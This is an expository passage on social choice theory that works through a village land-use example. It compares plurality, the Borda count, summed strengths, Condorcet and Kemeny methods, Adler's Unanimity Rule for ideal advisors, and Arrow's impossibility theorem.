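# Combining individual values into one recommendation for a group's action

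## One group, one action, different values

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can get from its members' differing views to a single decision. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and mathematicians have all worked on it, with examples ranging from a national electorate to a few friends picking a restaurant. In each case the group will take one action, and its members disagree about which action is worth taking. The problem also arises in ethics, because anyone who asks what a family or a town ought to do, and who thinks the members' values should bear on the answer, needs a way to get from many values to one action.

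A small invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. Seventeen villagers jointly own a plot of land, which they can use for only one of three things, a playground (A), a clinic (B) or a flood wall (C). The villagers fall into three blocs. Members of the same bloc rank the three uses in the same order and agree on how much each use matters to them, scored from 0 to 10.

| Villagers | Ranking | Strength for A | Strength for B | Strength for C |
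|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A over B over C | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | B over C over A | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | C over A over B | 2 | 0 | 10 |

An *option* is an action the group could take, and the group will take exactly one. A *strength* is a number for how much an option matters to a member. We assume that strengths are comparable between members, so a 10 from one villager means as much as a 10 from another. A *profile* is the list of all the members' rankings or ratings, and the table is a profile in short form. The arithmetic is the same whether a ranking records a *preference*, which orders the options by what the villager wants, or a *value judgment*, which orders them by how good the villager believes they are.

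An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes any profile and returns a collective ranking or a chosen option. Without ties, each villager can rank three options in six ways, so the village has about 17 trillion possible profiles, and a rule has to return a result for every one of them. A *recommendation* is the option that a rule or an argument picks for the group to take.

### Three rules and three recommendations

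Under plurality rule, the most familiar method, each villager names a favourite and the option with the most supporters wins. The playground has 7 supporters, the clinic 6 and the flood wall 4, so the village builds the playground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists plurality rule as the most widely used voting method. It is easy to run and counts everybody once.

Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French naval officer and mathematician, thought plurality voting was badly flawed. His *On elections by ballot* imagines 21 electors and three candidates. Eight electors put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins. But the other thirteen all rank A last, so A would lose a straight contest with either B or C by 13 votes to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third. The village's playground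 is a less bad winner than A, because it would lose a straight contest with the wall but beat the clinic.

Borda's remedy, now called the Borda count, uses each villager's whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The playground gets 14 points from the seven villagers who ranked it first and 4 from the four who ranked it second, for a total of 18. The clinic gets 12 points from first places and 7 from second places, for a total of 19. The wall gets 8 and 6, for a total of 14, so the clinic beats the playground by one point.

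Borda also showed that you can get the same totals by holding a vote on every pair of options and adding up the votes each option receives. The clinic gets 6 votes against the playground and 13 against the wall, which again makes 19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a pairing of profiles with results, so these two procedures are the same rule even though people follow different instructions to reach the result.

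Borda argued that the step from first place to second should count for as much as the step from second to third, because a ranking alone gives no reason to put the middle candidate closer to one end than the other. He also argued that a given place should be worth the same on every ballot, because the electors are equals.

In the village, we have scores as well as rankings, and no group's scores are evenly spaced. The seven score the clinic 4 points below the playground and the wall 1 point below the clinic. The six score the wall 1 point below the clinic and the playground 9 points below the wall. The four score their second choice 8 points below the wall and their third choice 2 points below their second.

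A third rule uses this information by adding up the strengths:

- A: 7 × 10 + 6 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 78
- B: 7 × 6 + 6 × 10 + 4 × 0 = 102
- C: 7 × 5 + 6 × 9 + 4 × 10 = 129

The flood wall wins easily, although it had the lowest Borda score and only four villagers ranked it first, the fewest for any option. Those four care about little else, and the six who want the clinic care almost as much about the wall.

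| Rule | A | B | C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 7 | 6 | 4 | A, the playground |
| Borda count | 18 | 19 | 14 | B, the clinic |
| Sum of strengths | 78 | 102 | 129 | C, the flood wall |

The sum of strengths uses the most information, but that makes it right only if the numbers are comparable between people, which many economists have denied, and if something justifies adding them.

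All three rules also rely on honest answers. Critics of the Borda count saw early on that electors could put their favourite's strongest rival at the bottom of the list. Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men" (Suzumura 2002, *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on social choice). In the village, the playground would win by 18 points to 17 if just two of the seven moved the clinic from second place to last.

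### The majority cycle

The village might try to avoid the disagreement by comparing the options two at a time. With only two options, the count of first places and the Borda count always agree, and no method seems fairer than letting the majority decide.

The playground (A) beats the clinic (B) by 11 votes to 6, because the seven and the four rank it higher. The clinic beats the wall (C) by 13 to 4, with the support of the seven and the six. But the wall beats the playground by 10 to 7, with the support of the six and the four. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't give the village a consistent ranking of the three projects.

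This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. Each villager's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are not, because different people make up the majority on different pairs. Whatever the village picks, a majority would prefer something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) observes of a smaller example that each voter has a best option while the group, judged by majorities, has none.

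A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose the village votes on one pair, drops the loser and puts the winner against the remaining option. The option that enters last then always wins. If the first vote is between the playground and the clinic, the playground wins and then loses to the wall. Starting with the clinic and the wall leads to the playground, and starting with the wall and the playground leads to the clinic.

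Legislatures often work in much this way. The American economist Kenneth Arrow thought the pattern had shown up in Congress. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he cited the fate of proposals for federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Condorcet thought majority voting could still be used when its results formed a cycle. *The French Connection*, Barnett's study of the two French authors, translates Condorcet's first example, in which 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Condorcet took such a result as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain. When a decision could not wait, he advised accepting the majority verdicts in order of size, starting with the largest, and leaving out the weakest.

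In Condorcet's example, the weakest verdict is the one for A over B, and without it B wins. In the village, the weakest is the one for the wall over the playground, 10 to 7, and without it the playground wins. (His instructions for more than three options are vague, and scholars have argued over what he meant.) So from the same three pairwise votes, Condorcet's method would choose the playground and Borda's would choose the clinic.

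Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count can choose different winners even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate, the *Condorcet winner*, beats each of the others head-to-head. The Borda count selects a rival instead, and both choices still have defenders. The rival loses to the Condorcet winner by 11 to 10 and does equally well against the third candidate, but beats the fourth by 21 to 0, while the Condorcet winner beats the fourth by only 14 to 7.

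How common cycles are depends on how people's rankings are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if every possible combination of people's rankings is equally likely, cycles become more frequent as voters and options are added, and are probable in a large electorate. But it also reports that some systematic departures from that assumption, even small ones, can make cycles much rarer. The village example shows that a cycle is possible, but it isn't evidence of how often cycles occur in real groups.

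### Choosing, ranking and unanimity

The village has to choose one option, but it does not have to rank the other two. Theorists often ask for a full collective ranking anyway, because circumstances change. Arrow had in mind a community that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, sometimes with an option missing. It could rank everything once and afterwards take the highest option still available. If surveyors found that the plot could not support a wall, a village that had ranked its options by summed strengths would already know to build the clinic. A group that will act only once, with every option open, often does not need a full ranking.

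The least controversial demand on a collective ranking is the *Pareto condition*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which requires the group to rank one option above another if every member does. It doesn't settle any of the village's choices, because the villagers disagree about every pair of options. Suppose someone proposes a smaller clinic (D), which all seventeen villagers rank just below the full one (B). The condition now places B above D, which rules out D but leaves the original disagreement unresolved. Suzumura makes a similar complaint about economic policy, where unanimity is of little use by itself because almost any measure helps some people at the expense of others.

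Counting first places can violate the Pareto condition when it is used to rank all the options, but not when it is used only to choose a winner. If the options also included a car park (E), which everybody ranked last, neither it nor the small clinic (D) would get any first places. The count would rank them equal, even though all seventeen villagers ranked D above E. But the winner is always somebody's favourite, so there cannot be another option that everyone prefers to it.

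Part of a group can also be unanimous. A *subgroup* is any set of members, and two subgroups *overlap* if they share a member. Seventeen villagers form 131,071 subgroups, counting each single villager and the whole village. Three of these are the majorities behind the cycle. Each is unanimous about its own pair of options, and they overlap heavily because every villager belongs to exactly two of them. If the village builds the playground, ten people agree that the wall would have been better. If it builds the clinic, eleven agree that the playground would have been better, and if it builds the wall, thirteen agree that the clinic would have been.

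### Origins

According to the political scientist Iain McLean, whom Barnett quotes, scholars discovered voting theory four times and lost it after each of the first three. The first discovery came in the Middle Ages, when Ramon Llull (c. 1235–1315) proposed voting on pairs of candidates and Nicolas Cusanus (1401–1464) proposed a variant of the Borda count, both for church elections. Neither gave a mathematical justification for his method.

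Borda and Condorcet developed a theory of voting in the 1780s. According to Barnett, Condorcet announced his book to the French Academy of Sciences on 14 July 1784, and Borda read his own paper there a week later, apparently to establish priority. Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had Borda's paper included in its volume for 1781, which was still in press, and his own book followed in 1785. The Academy used Borda's method to elect its members until 1800, when a new member, Napoleon Bonaparte, attacked it. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, worked out much of the theory again in nineteenth-century Oxford, but few people outside Oxford noticed.

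Suzumura traces the idea of adding up strengths to a separate source, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of the two Frenchmen. Bentham judged laws and policies by the total happiness they produced.

The modern subject dates from Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Earlier writers had looked for faults in particular procedures. Arrow instead listed a few conditions that any reasonable procedure might have to meet, and proved that no procedure meets them all when there are three or more options.

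A better voting method would answer at most one of the village's three questions: how to combine the members' values. The answer depends on what the rankings and strengths stand for and on which information a rule may use.

The village must also ask whom the action has to serve. An action can have a good total and still be very bad for somebody. The playground is worth nothing to six villagers and the clinic is worth nothing to four, while nobody scores the wall below 5. Perhaps an acceptable action has to be justifiable to each person separately, or to each subgroup. Villagers also belong to other groups, which may have their own claims on what they do.

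A group may also have to settle questions about itself, such as which rule to use. The seven get their way if the village counts first places, the six if it uses the Borda count, and the four if it adds up strengths, so a disagreement about land easily becomes one about rules. To choose a rule, the villagers need a rule for choosing rules. This threatens a *regress*, an endless series in which answering each question first requires answering another of the same kind. A similar problem arises if they disagree about who counts as a villager, or if one of them wants only whatever the others want.

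## What is being combined: interests, preferences or moral judgments

The village's table shows how each villager ranks the playground (A), the clinic (B) and the flood wall (C), but not which question they were answering. It might have been "Which would be best for you?", "Which do you want?" or "Which would be best for the village?" A childless villager with a weak heart could sincerely give a different ranking each time. The same totals support different conclusions depending on the question.

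### Three problems with the same form

Matthew Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) distinguishes three formally similar problems. In each, a collective ranking must respond to the rankings of some set of people and respect their unanimous views.

Adler calls one of them *interest aggregation*, and it rests on two premises. The first is that one option is morally better than another if it leaves someone better off and no one worse off. The second is that a person is better off with whatever she would prefer if she were rational, well informed and thinking only of herself. People often want things that do them no good, so Adler says that their actual preferences need "laundering" first. Given both premises, the question of what is good for the village becomes how to combine seventeen laundered preferences. Anyone who thinks that rights or promises matter apart from well-being can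 reject the first premise, and with it this reason for combining interests.

Designing a voting rule is a different problem, in which an institution gives a group of voters a choice and needs a procedure for them to follow. Nearly every moral theory allows for such institutions, so the problem doesn't depend on any one theory of what is good. Whether the voters are thinking of themselves or of the common good, we may want the rule to respect what they all agree on.

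Adler focuses on the third problem, which comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral facts are and whether they exist. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. If people would still disagree under those conditions, the theory needs a rule for deriving the moral facts from their differing preferences. Adler found that metaethicists had never discussed this problem at length.

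Suppose the four villagers who want the wall live beside the river. If the scores record interests, their 10s for the wall reflect the harm a flood would do them. If the villagers vote, the four ballots count whatever the reasons behind them. If the rankings are supposed to express moral preferences, the four villagers' rankings count only if they would keep those rankings after setting aside where they live.

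### What a recommendation can claim

Suppose a rule recommends the clinic, and the seven villagers who wanted a playground ask why they should accept it. One answer is that the villagers' rankings, combined by this rule, *make* the clinic the right choice, so the village has nothing further to be wrong about. Another is that the clinic is probably the best use of the land and the vote is good evidence of it, in which case all seventeen could still be mistaken. A third is that the procedure was fair to everyone, so the losers should accept the result even if they think it a bad one.

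These answers can lead to different rules. Adler argues that if the rankings make an option right, everyone's should count equally, because nobody has special expertise about a fact that everyone's preferences create. If the rankings are only evidence of which option is right, better judges should count for more. According to the economist Peyton Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994), the best weight for each vote in a choice between two options is proportional to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. A committee member who is right 90 percent of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 percent of the time. A village that cared mainly about fairness would probably reject such unequal weights.

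The best-known formal argument from fairness is a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a rule for choosing between two options should return a result for every combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. It should also respond to changes of mind, so that a tie becomes a win for whichever option gains a vote. Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. None of the conditions concerns the quality of the winning option, and the theorem covers only two options, so it does not resolve the village's majority cycle.

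The argument from evidence goes back to Condorcet. His *jury theorem* also concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose the village were choosing only between the playground and the clinic, and each villager had a 60 percent chance of identifying the better one. The majority would then be right about 80 percent of the time. But if each villager had a 40 percent chance, the majority would be right about 20 percent of the time, and the village would do better to ask one person.

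Independence is the harder condition to meet. Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that votes can still be correlated because of common causes, such as the same misleading witness. If we look only at cases with the same shared evidence, the votes may be independent, but in some of those cases the evidence misleads nearly everyone, and the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, replace the assumption that voters are always competent with the weaker one that they tend to be. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability levels off short of certainty.

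The jury theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare several ways of asking British voters about membership of the European Union. Voters who answer "Do you prefer to remain?" report a preference, while those who answer "Is membership better for the UK?" make a judgment that could be true or false. The 2016 referendum question was whether the country "should" remain, and Dietrich and Spiekermann think that whether this has a correct answer depends on one's metaethics. If the villagers were only reporting what they want, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

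### Ideal advisors

The claim that people's rankings make an option right is hard to believe when the people are actual villagers, who may be selfish or badly informed. Its defenders therefore appeal to the rankings that improved versions of people would give. Adler groups these views as *ideal-advisor theories* and discusses four philosophers.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything vividly, has no stake in the matter and no strong feelings about it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

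According to Peter Railton, what is good for you depends on what a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want for you as you actually are. In his view, an act is morally wrong if people in general would disapprove of allowing it, supposing they had full information and cared impartially about everyone affected.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances if all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. He treated moral reasons as one kind of reason for action.

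Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts it with the relevant facts. He also held that an act is wrong if it would violate any moral code that all fully rational people would support for the society they expected to live in.

Adler thinks these theories have several attractions. They rely only on facts about psychology, and they explain how people can be mistaken about morality, since what I want now may differ from what I would want if I knew more. They also explain why moral beliefs tend to motivate people, because it is hard to be indifferent to what a calmer and better informed person like me would want me to do.

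Railton's account of a person's own good has only one advisor, so her preferences determine what is good for that person. But the accounts of right and wrong refer to *any* ideal observer, *people in general* or *all* rational agents, and several advisors may disagree. Brandt suggested that if fully rational people turned out to support different codes, "wrong" might have to mean wrong by the code that the speaker would support if fully rational. This avoids the need to combine anything, but the village could then end up with a separate morality for each bloc. A philosopher who wants one moral truth about the plot has to show that the advisors would agree or supply an aggregation rule.

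### The Unanimity Rule

Adler set out to find which rules could do the job. He allows an advisor to leave two options unranked, and allows the moral ranking to have gaps as well. But each ranking must be consistent. If it puts X level with Y or higher, and Y level with Z or higher, it must also put X level with Z or higher. He then proposes these conditions:

- **Pareto:** if every advisor ranks one option above another, it is morally better.
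- **Intermediate Pareto:** if every advisor ranks one option at least as high as another, it is at least as good.
- **Anonymity:** if the advisors swapped rankings with each other, the moral ranking would stay the same.
- **Independence:** how two options compare depends only on how the advisors rank those two.
- **Consistency across situations:** if the advisors rank two different sets of options in the same pattern, the moral rankings of the two sets also have the same pattern.

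Arrow had shown that no rule satisfies a similar list of conditions if the collective ranking must be complete. Adler proves that if the ranking can have gaps, there are more than two options, and every profile is possible, only the *Unanimity Rule* satisfies the first four conditions. John Weymark proved a closely related result in 1984. Under the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another if every advisor ranks it at least as high, and better if at least one advisor also ranks it higher. Otherwise, the two options are unranked.

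It may seem odd that a near-unanimous verdict isn't enough. Suppose that it were, and that 16 advisors out of 17 could settle any pair. Now let fifteen advisors rank X over Y over Z, one rank Y over Z over X, and one rank Z over X over Y. Sixteen advisors put X above Y and sixteen put Y above Z, so X must be better than Z. But only fifteen advisors put X above Z. By Independence, nothing except their views on X and Z can matter to that comparison, so a verdict of 15 to 2 must be enough too. The same reasoning takes us from 15 to 14 and eventually down to 8. At that point eight advisors could overrule nine, while the nine could also overrule the eight, which is impossible. (The argument assumes that the rule treats all options alike, which Adler shows to follow from his conditions.)

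If we treat the three blocs in the village as advisors whose rankings would stay the same under full information and impartial thought, the Unanimity Rule leaves every pair of options unranked, because one bloc disagrees with the others on each pair. The bloc of six disagrees over the playground versus the clinic, the bloc of four over the clinic versus the wall, and the bloc of seven over the wall versus the playground. The sizes of the blocs make no difference, because a single dissenter among the seventeen would be enough to leave a pair unranked.

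Leaving two options unranked is different from judging them equally good. Everyone in the village ranks the smaller clinic (D) just below the full one (B), so the rule places B above D. If the playground and the full clinic were equally good, the playground would have to be better than the small clinic. But the bloc of six ranks both clinics above the playground and the others rank both below it, so the rule doesn't rank the playground against either clinic. The village learns only that it shouldn't build the small clinic when it could build the full one.

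A philosopher could accept that result, because there may be no fact about whether a clinic is morally better than a flood wall. But the village still has to build something, so it would need to choose on some other basis, such as the fairness of a vote.

### Would ideal advisors agree?

Smith denied that fully rational people could go on disagreeing. Smith held that a rational desire must belong to a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible and that the agent can justify. For Smith, part of what it means to justify something is that other people could also recognise the justification. If two equally rational advisors had the same information and still wanted different things, it seems that neither could justify their desires in a way the other would recognise.

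Adler replies that whether the advisors would agree depends on which justifications they may offer. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she grew up with, and another may prefer modern painting for the same reason. They can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. An impartial moral view can be justified in the same way. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. To guarantee agreement, Smith must rule out justifications that refer to a person's own values. But in a long tradition from Hume to modern economics, being rational requires only that one's preferences be consistent with each other. Adler thinks either view is reasonable, so convergence remains possible but unproved.

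Smith had an answer to the objection that people's tastes differ. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give her a reason to go there. Fully rational people might therefore agree about what to do in every possible set of circumstances, including one's own tastes. David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, accepts that this deals with tastes but thinks that it leaves a harder problem. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even in a life in which he would enjoy cruelty. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and then agree on all the rest. Some people, for example, want to dress fashionably even in a life in which they would not care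 about clothes, and Smith needs full rationality to remove even that difference.

Smith also appeals to history, where moral argument has often produced agreement on questions that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that much of this agreement had other causes, such as a shared religion or upbringing, or the weak position of the people who might have objected. Smith would need cases in which accurate information and good reasoning led very different cultures to agree, and Sobel finds none in Smith's book. A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect fully coherent desires to converge as to expect convergence in beliefs about what we can know without observation. This helps Smith only if we have good reason to expect those beliefs to converge.

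Smith was willing to accept that there would be no moral facts if rational agents' desires did not converge. Sobel finds the same view about reasons in general hard to take seriously, because it implies that a person would have no reason to avoid pain unless all rational agents agreed in their desires. Adler points out that the Unanimity Rule has a less drastic result, since it yields a moral fact wherever the advisors agree about a pair, even if they disagree about many others.

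Even if Smith is right that there is a right answer and that the villagers' idealised selves would all recognise it, the actual villagers have only the seventeen rankings in the table. They would have to treat those rankings as evidence, and all the worries about independence would apply again.

### Fewer possible profiles

Ideal advisors could perhaps disagree, but not in every conceivable way. Adler imagines three options that are identical except that the first involves torturing no babies, the second torturing ten and the third torturing 100,000. It is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer the third. If the options are instead a physical injury, a loss of liberty and a period of suffering, any ranking seems possible.

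When few enough profiles are possible, other rules can satisfy the first four conditions. Majority rule does, for example, if the number of advisors is odd and their rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, like tax rates from low to high, so that each advisor likes options less the further they are from their favourite on either side. With three options, nobody can then rank the middle one last. In the village, each option is last on somebody's list, so no arrangement works.

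Adler's fifth condition makes this solution much harder to defend. Suppose majority rule worked for the advisors' views on land use because only single-peaked profiles were possible there. If every profile is possible for some other set of three options, the rule for that set must be the Unanimity Rule. Any pattern of rankings that could arise about land could also arise about the other set, and the fifth condition requires the same result in both cases. So the Unanimity Rule must govern land use as well. A philosopher could reply that preferences create moral facts differently for land and for injuries, but Adler thinks this goes against the main idea of an ideal-advisor theory, which is that the advisors' preferences are meant to settle the moral facts by themselves, whatever the options are.

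### Giving up Independence

That leaves Independence, which Adler finds plausible for moral comparisons. Suppose a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that leaves them freer. It would be strange if the answer depended on whether the government was also considering a health programme. But Adler also describes an argument that if Independence and some very plausible conditions together leave almost every disputed pair unranked, we might reasonably drop Independence. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend doing so for a related problem, in which people's preferences about whose life to live are used to compare how well off different people are.

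Dropping Independence allows the use of the Borda count, which selects the clinic. A philosopher could also drop the consistency condition and consider how strongly people value each option as well as how they rank the options, which would favour the flood wall.

Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths of the right kind for adding up. We can sensibly say that Ron should spend his money on treating his headaches and not on a bigger television, because the treatment would make more difference to his life. It would be weird to say that Ron should give to Oxfam and not to Greenpeace because preventing hunger would make more difference to his "moral satisfaction". If that is right, it makes sense to add up the villagers' scores when they measure interests, but perhaps not when they measure moral conviction. The wall's high total would then be a reason to build it only if the scores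 measure interests. The argument isn't decisive, though, because people also say that one outcome is *much* worse than another, which sounds like a claim about degree.

### The closest ranking

The mathematician John Kemeny suggested in 1959 that a group should adopt whichever ranking is closest to its members' rankings. The *Kemeny rule* measures distance by counting the pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order. Each of the seventeen villagers makes three pairwise judgments, for a total of 51, and each possible ranking agrees with some of them:

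| Collective ranking | Judgments it agrees with | Judgments it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 11 + 13 + 7 = 31 | 20 |
| B over C over A | 13 + 10 + 6 = 29 | 22 |
| B over A over C | 6 + 13 + 7 = 26 | 25 |
| C over A over B | 10 + 11 + 4 = 25 | 26 |
| A over C over B | 7 + 4 + 11 = 22 | 29 |
| C over B over A | 4 + 6 + 10 = 20 | 31 |

So the Kemeny rule recommends the playground. Like Condorcet's method, it overrules only the smallest of the three majorities.

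Young explains why the two methods agree. Suppose there is a true ranking, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of judging any pair correctly, and the judgments are independent. Then the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be true. If the villagers are right 60 percent of the time, each extra judgment in favour of a ranking makes it one and a half times as likely. The top ranking leads the next by two judgments, so it is 2.25 times as likely to be true. If all six rankings seemed equally likely before the vote, the top one now has about a 59 percent chance of being true.

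That lead depends on counting seventeen separate opinions. The members of each bloc agree about everything, which may mean that their views came from the same source. If so, the village has only three independent opinions, one per bloc, and nine pairwise judgments. Each bloc's ranking then agrees with five of the nine, and the Kemeny rule produces a three-way tie.

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, argues that choosing the closest ranking is a good way to combine value judgments but a bad way to combine preferences. A person's value judgments can differ from her preferences. For example, she might think the clinic is better for the village but still want the playground for her own children.

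To see his argument, suppose the village is comparing two designs for the clinic. Five villagers rank the brick design above the timber one, and the other twelve rank them equally. If these are preferences, the village should prefer brick, since that would please five people and disappoint nobody. This follows from a stronger version of the Pareto condition, which applies when some people rank one option higher and nobody ranks it lower. But if the rankings are value judgments, the twelve are also expressing an opinion, that neither design is better. Each villager's opinion deserves equal weight, so the village as a body should judge the designs equally good.

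The closest ranking always sides with the twelve. Let *k* be the distance between "brick is better" and "the designs are equal". If the village adopts the first view, it is at distance *k* from each of twelve people, or 12*k* in total. If it adopts the second, the total is only 5*k*. This holds for any measure of distance, because *k* is always more than zero. (With a third option in between, Rabinowicz notes, the result can change.)

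The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to the claim about preferences. If the village prefers brick, he argued, it should be willing to pay extra for it, but he questioned why it should pay for something that only five people care about. Rabinowicz replied that it should pay, but only a little.

The contrast matters less than it first seems for a group that just has to act. Rabinowicz concedes in a footnote that if the village only has to pick one best design, it should pick brick even when the rankings are value judgments. All seventeen think brick is at least as good as timber, and only twelve think timber is at least as good as brick. His argument also depends on people who rank two options equally. No villager does this with the uses of the plot, so the argument gives the village no reason to avoid the Kemeny rule, even if the table records preferences. Young thinks the rule suits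 both purposes. When people differ in their values and there is no truth to find, he recommends the Kemeny ranking as a compromise, because it is a kind of median that extreme opinions cannot easily shift.

But which ranking is closest depends on how we measure distance. Rabinowicz worries that Kemeny's measure is too unfavourable to compromises. He describes another, by Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford, that counts how many places each option moves between two rankings. Options that tie share the average of their places. By this measure, the ranking of A over B over C is 40 places away from the villagers' rankings in total. A three-way tie is the closest ranking, at 34 places. The village would conclude that all three uses of the land are equally good, and would still have to decide which one to build.

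## Combining rankings

The Borda count, the Kemeny rule and counting first places each produced a ranking of the village's three options, but all three violate the Independence condition. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Independence but produces a cycle instead of a ranking. By Arrow's theorem, every rule based on rankings has some defect of this kind.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem is about rules that turn a profile of rankings into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions:

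- **Universal domain:** the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
- **Ordering:** the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties.
- **Pareto:** if every member ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose every strict ranking of one option above another automatically becomes the group's.

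Arrow proved that if a finite group of two or more people has at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

Universal domain is demanding because a rule must handle every possible profile, and allowing ties raises the village's total from 17 trillion to nearly nine quintillion. Majority voting fails only Ordering. The Borda count fails only Independence, since two of the seven can put the playground (A) ahead of the clinic (B) by moving the clinic to last place, without anyone changing their mind about which of the two is better. A rule that always ranked the wall (C) first, the clinic second and the playground third would fail only the Pareto condition. A rule that copied the oldest villager's ranking would fail only Non-dictatorship.

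A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary committee of three that votes by majority, with one member, Zelig, who always adopts the views of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator, though he only copies others. This is possible only because the profiles in which he disagrees with both other members never arise. If every profile is possible, a dictator gets his way even when the other sixteen villagers all disagree with him.

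### From the whole village to one villager

The usual proof uses *decisive* subgroups. A subgroup is decisive if the whole group ranks one option above another whenever all the subgroup's members do. The Pareto condition makes the whole village decisive. The proof shows that any decisive subgroup of two or more people contains a smaller one.

The proof first shows that a subgroup that can win one pair against everyone else can win every pair. Suppose the members of some subgroup rank A over B, everyone else ranks B over A, and the rule puts A above B. Now take a profile in which the subgroup ranks A over B over C and everyone else puts B first. By Independence, the rule still puts A above B. Everybody ranks B above C, so by the Pareto condition the rule does too, and by consistency it must put A above C. This holds however the outsiders rank A against C, so the subgroup settles that pair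 by itself. Similar arguments, with the options swapped, cover the other pairs.

The village's own profile shows how a decisive subgroup shrinks. Suppose the seven and the six together are decisive. All thirteen rank B over C, so the rule must too. It must also place A somewhere:

- If it puts A above C, the seven have won that pair against everyone else, because the other ten villagers rank C above A.
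- If it puts A level with C or lower, then A is below B, and the six have won that pair against the other eleven.

Either way, the winning bloc is decisive on its own. Since every profile is possible, we can split any decisive subgroup in two and give its halves and the outsiders the same three rankings. We repeat this until the decisive group is a single villager, who is therefore a dictator.

### The debate over Independence

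Most familiar voting methods avoid the theorem by violating Independence, so it matters whether Independence is a reasonable demand. Arrow first defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But nobody's ranking changes in that example, whereas Independence compares two profiles in which some rankings differ. Arrow's second argument, from 1963, was that we cannot observe people's preferences about infeasible options. This gives the village no reason to ignore the wall when it compares the playground with the clinic, because the wall is feasible and the villagers' opinions of it are as easy to observe as any others.

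The political theorist Gerry Mackie thinks the word "irrelevant" has misled people. In 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, were relevant to whether Americans preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, while their opinions of Abraham Lincoln were not. Iain McLean defends Independence on the practical ground that a voting method without it is grossly open to manipulation.

Some judgments about fairness also depend on information that Independence excludes. The economist Mark Fleurbaey imagines Ann with ten apples and two oranges, and Bob with three apples and eleven oranges. To tell whether either envies the other, we need to know how each would rank this division against the one in which they swap baskets. A rule that favours divisions without envy must therefore use people's rankings of the swap even when the swap is not one of the two divisions being compared.

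Saari argues in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* that Independence discards the information that each voter's ranking is consistent. The village's three majorities would be the same sizes as they are now if ten villagers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, four had the reverse preferences, one ranked A over B over C and two ranked B over A over C. A method that compares each pair of options separately can't distinguish that village, where most people's own preferences are cyclic, from the real one, so it is less surprising that the method produces a cycle. The Borda count uses the consistency of the rankings, since it counts how many options each villager ranks below a given one.

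Independence allows a rule to use facts other than rankings, such as how many people a flood would kill. But this does not avoid the theorem's conclusion, because these facts could affect the collective ranking only where the dictator was indifferent.

### Oligarchies and vetoes

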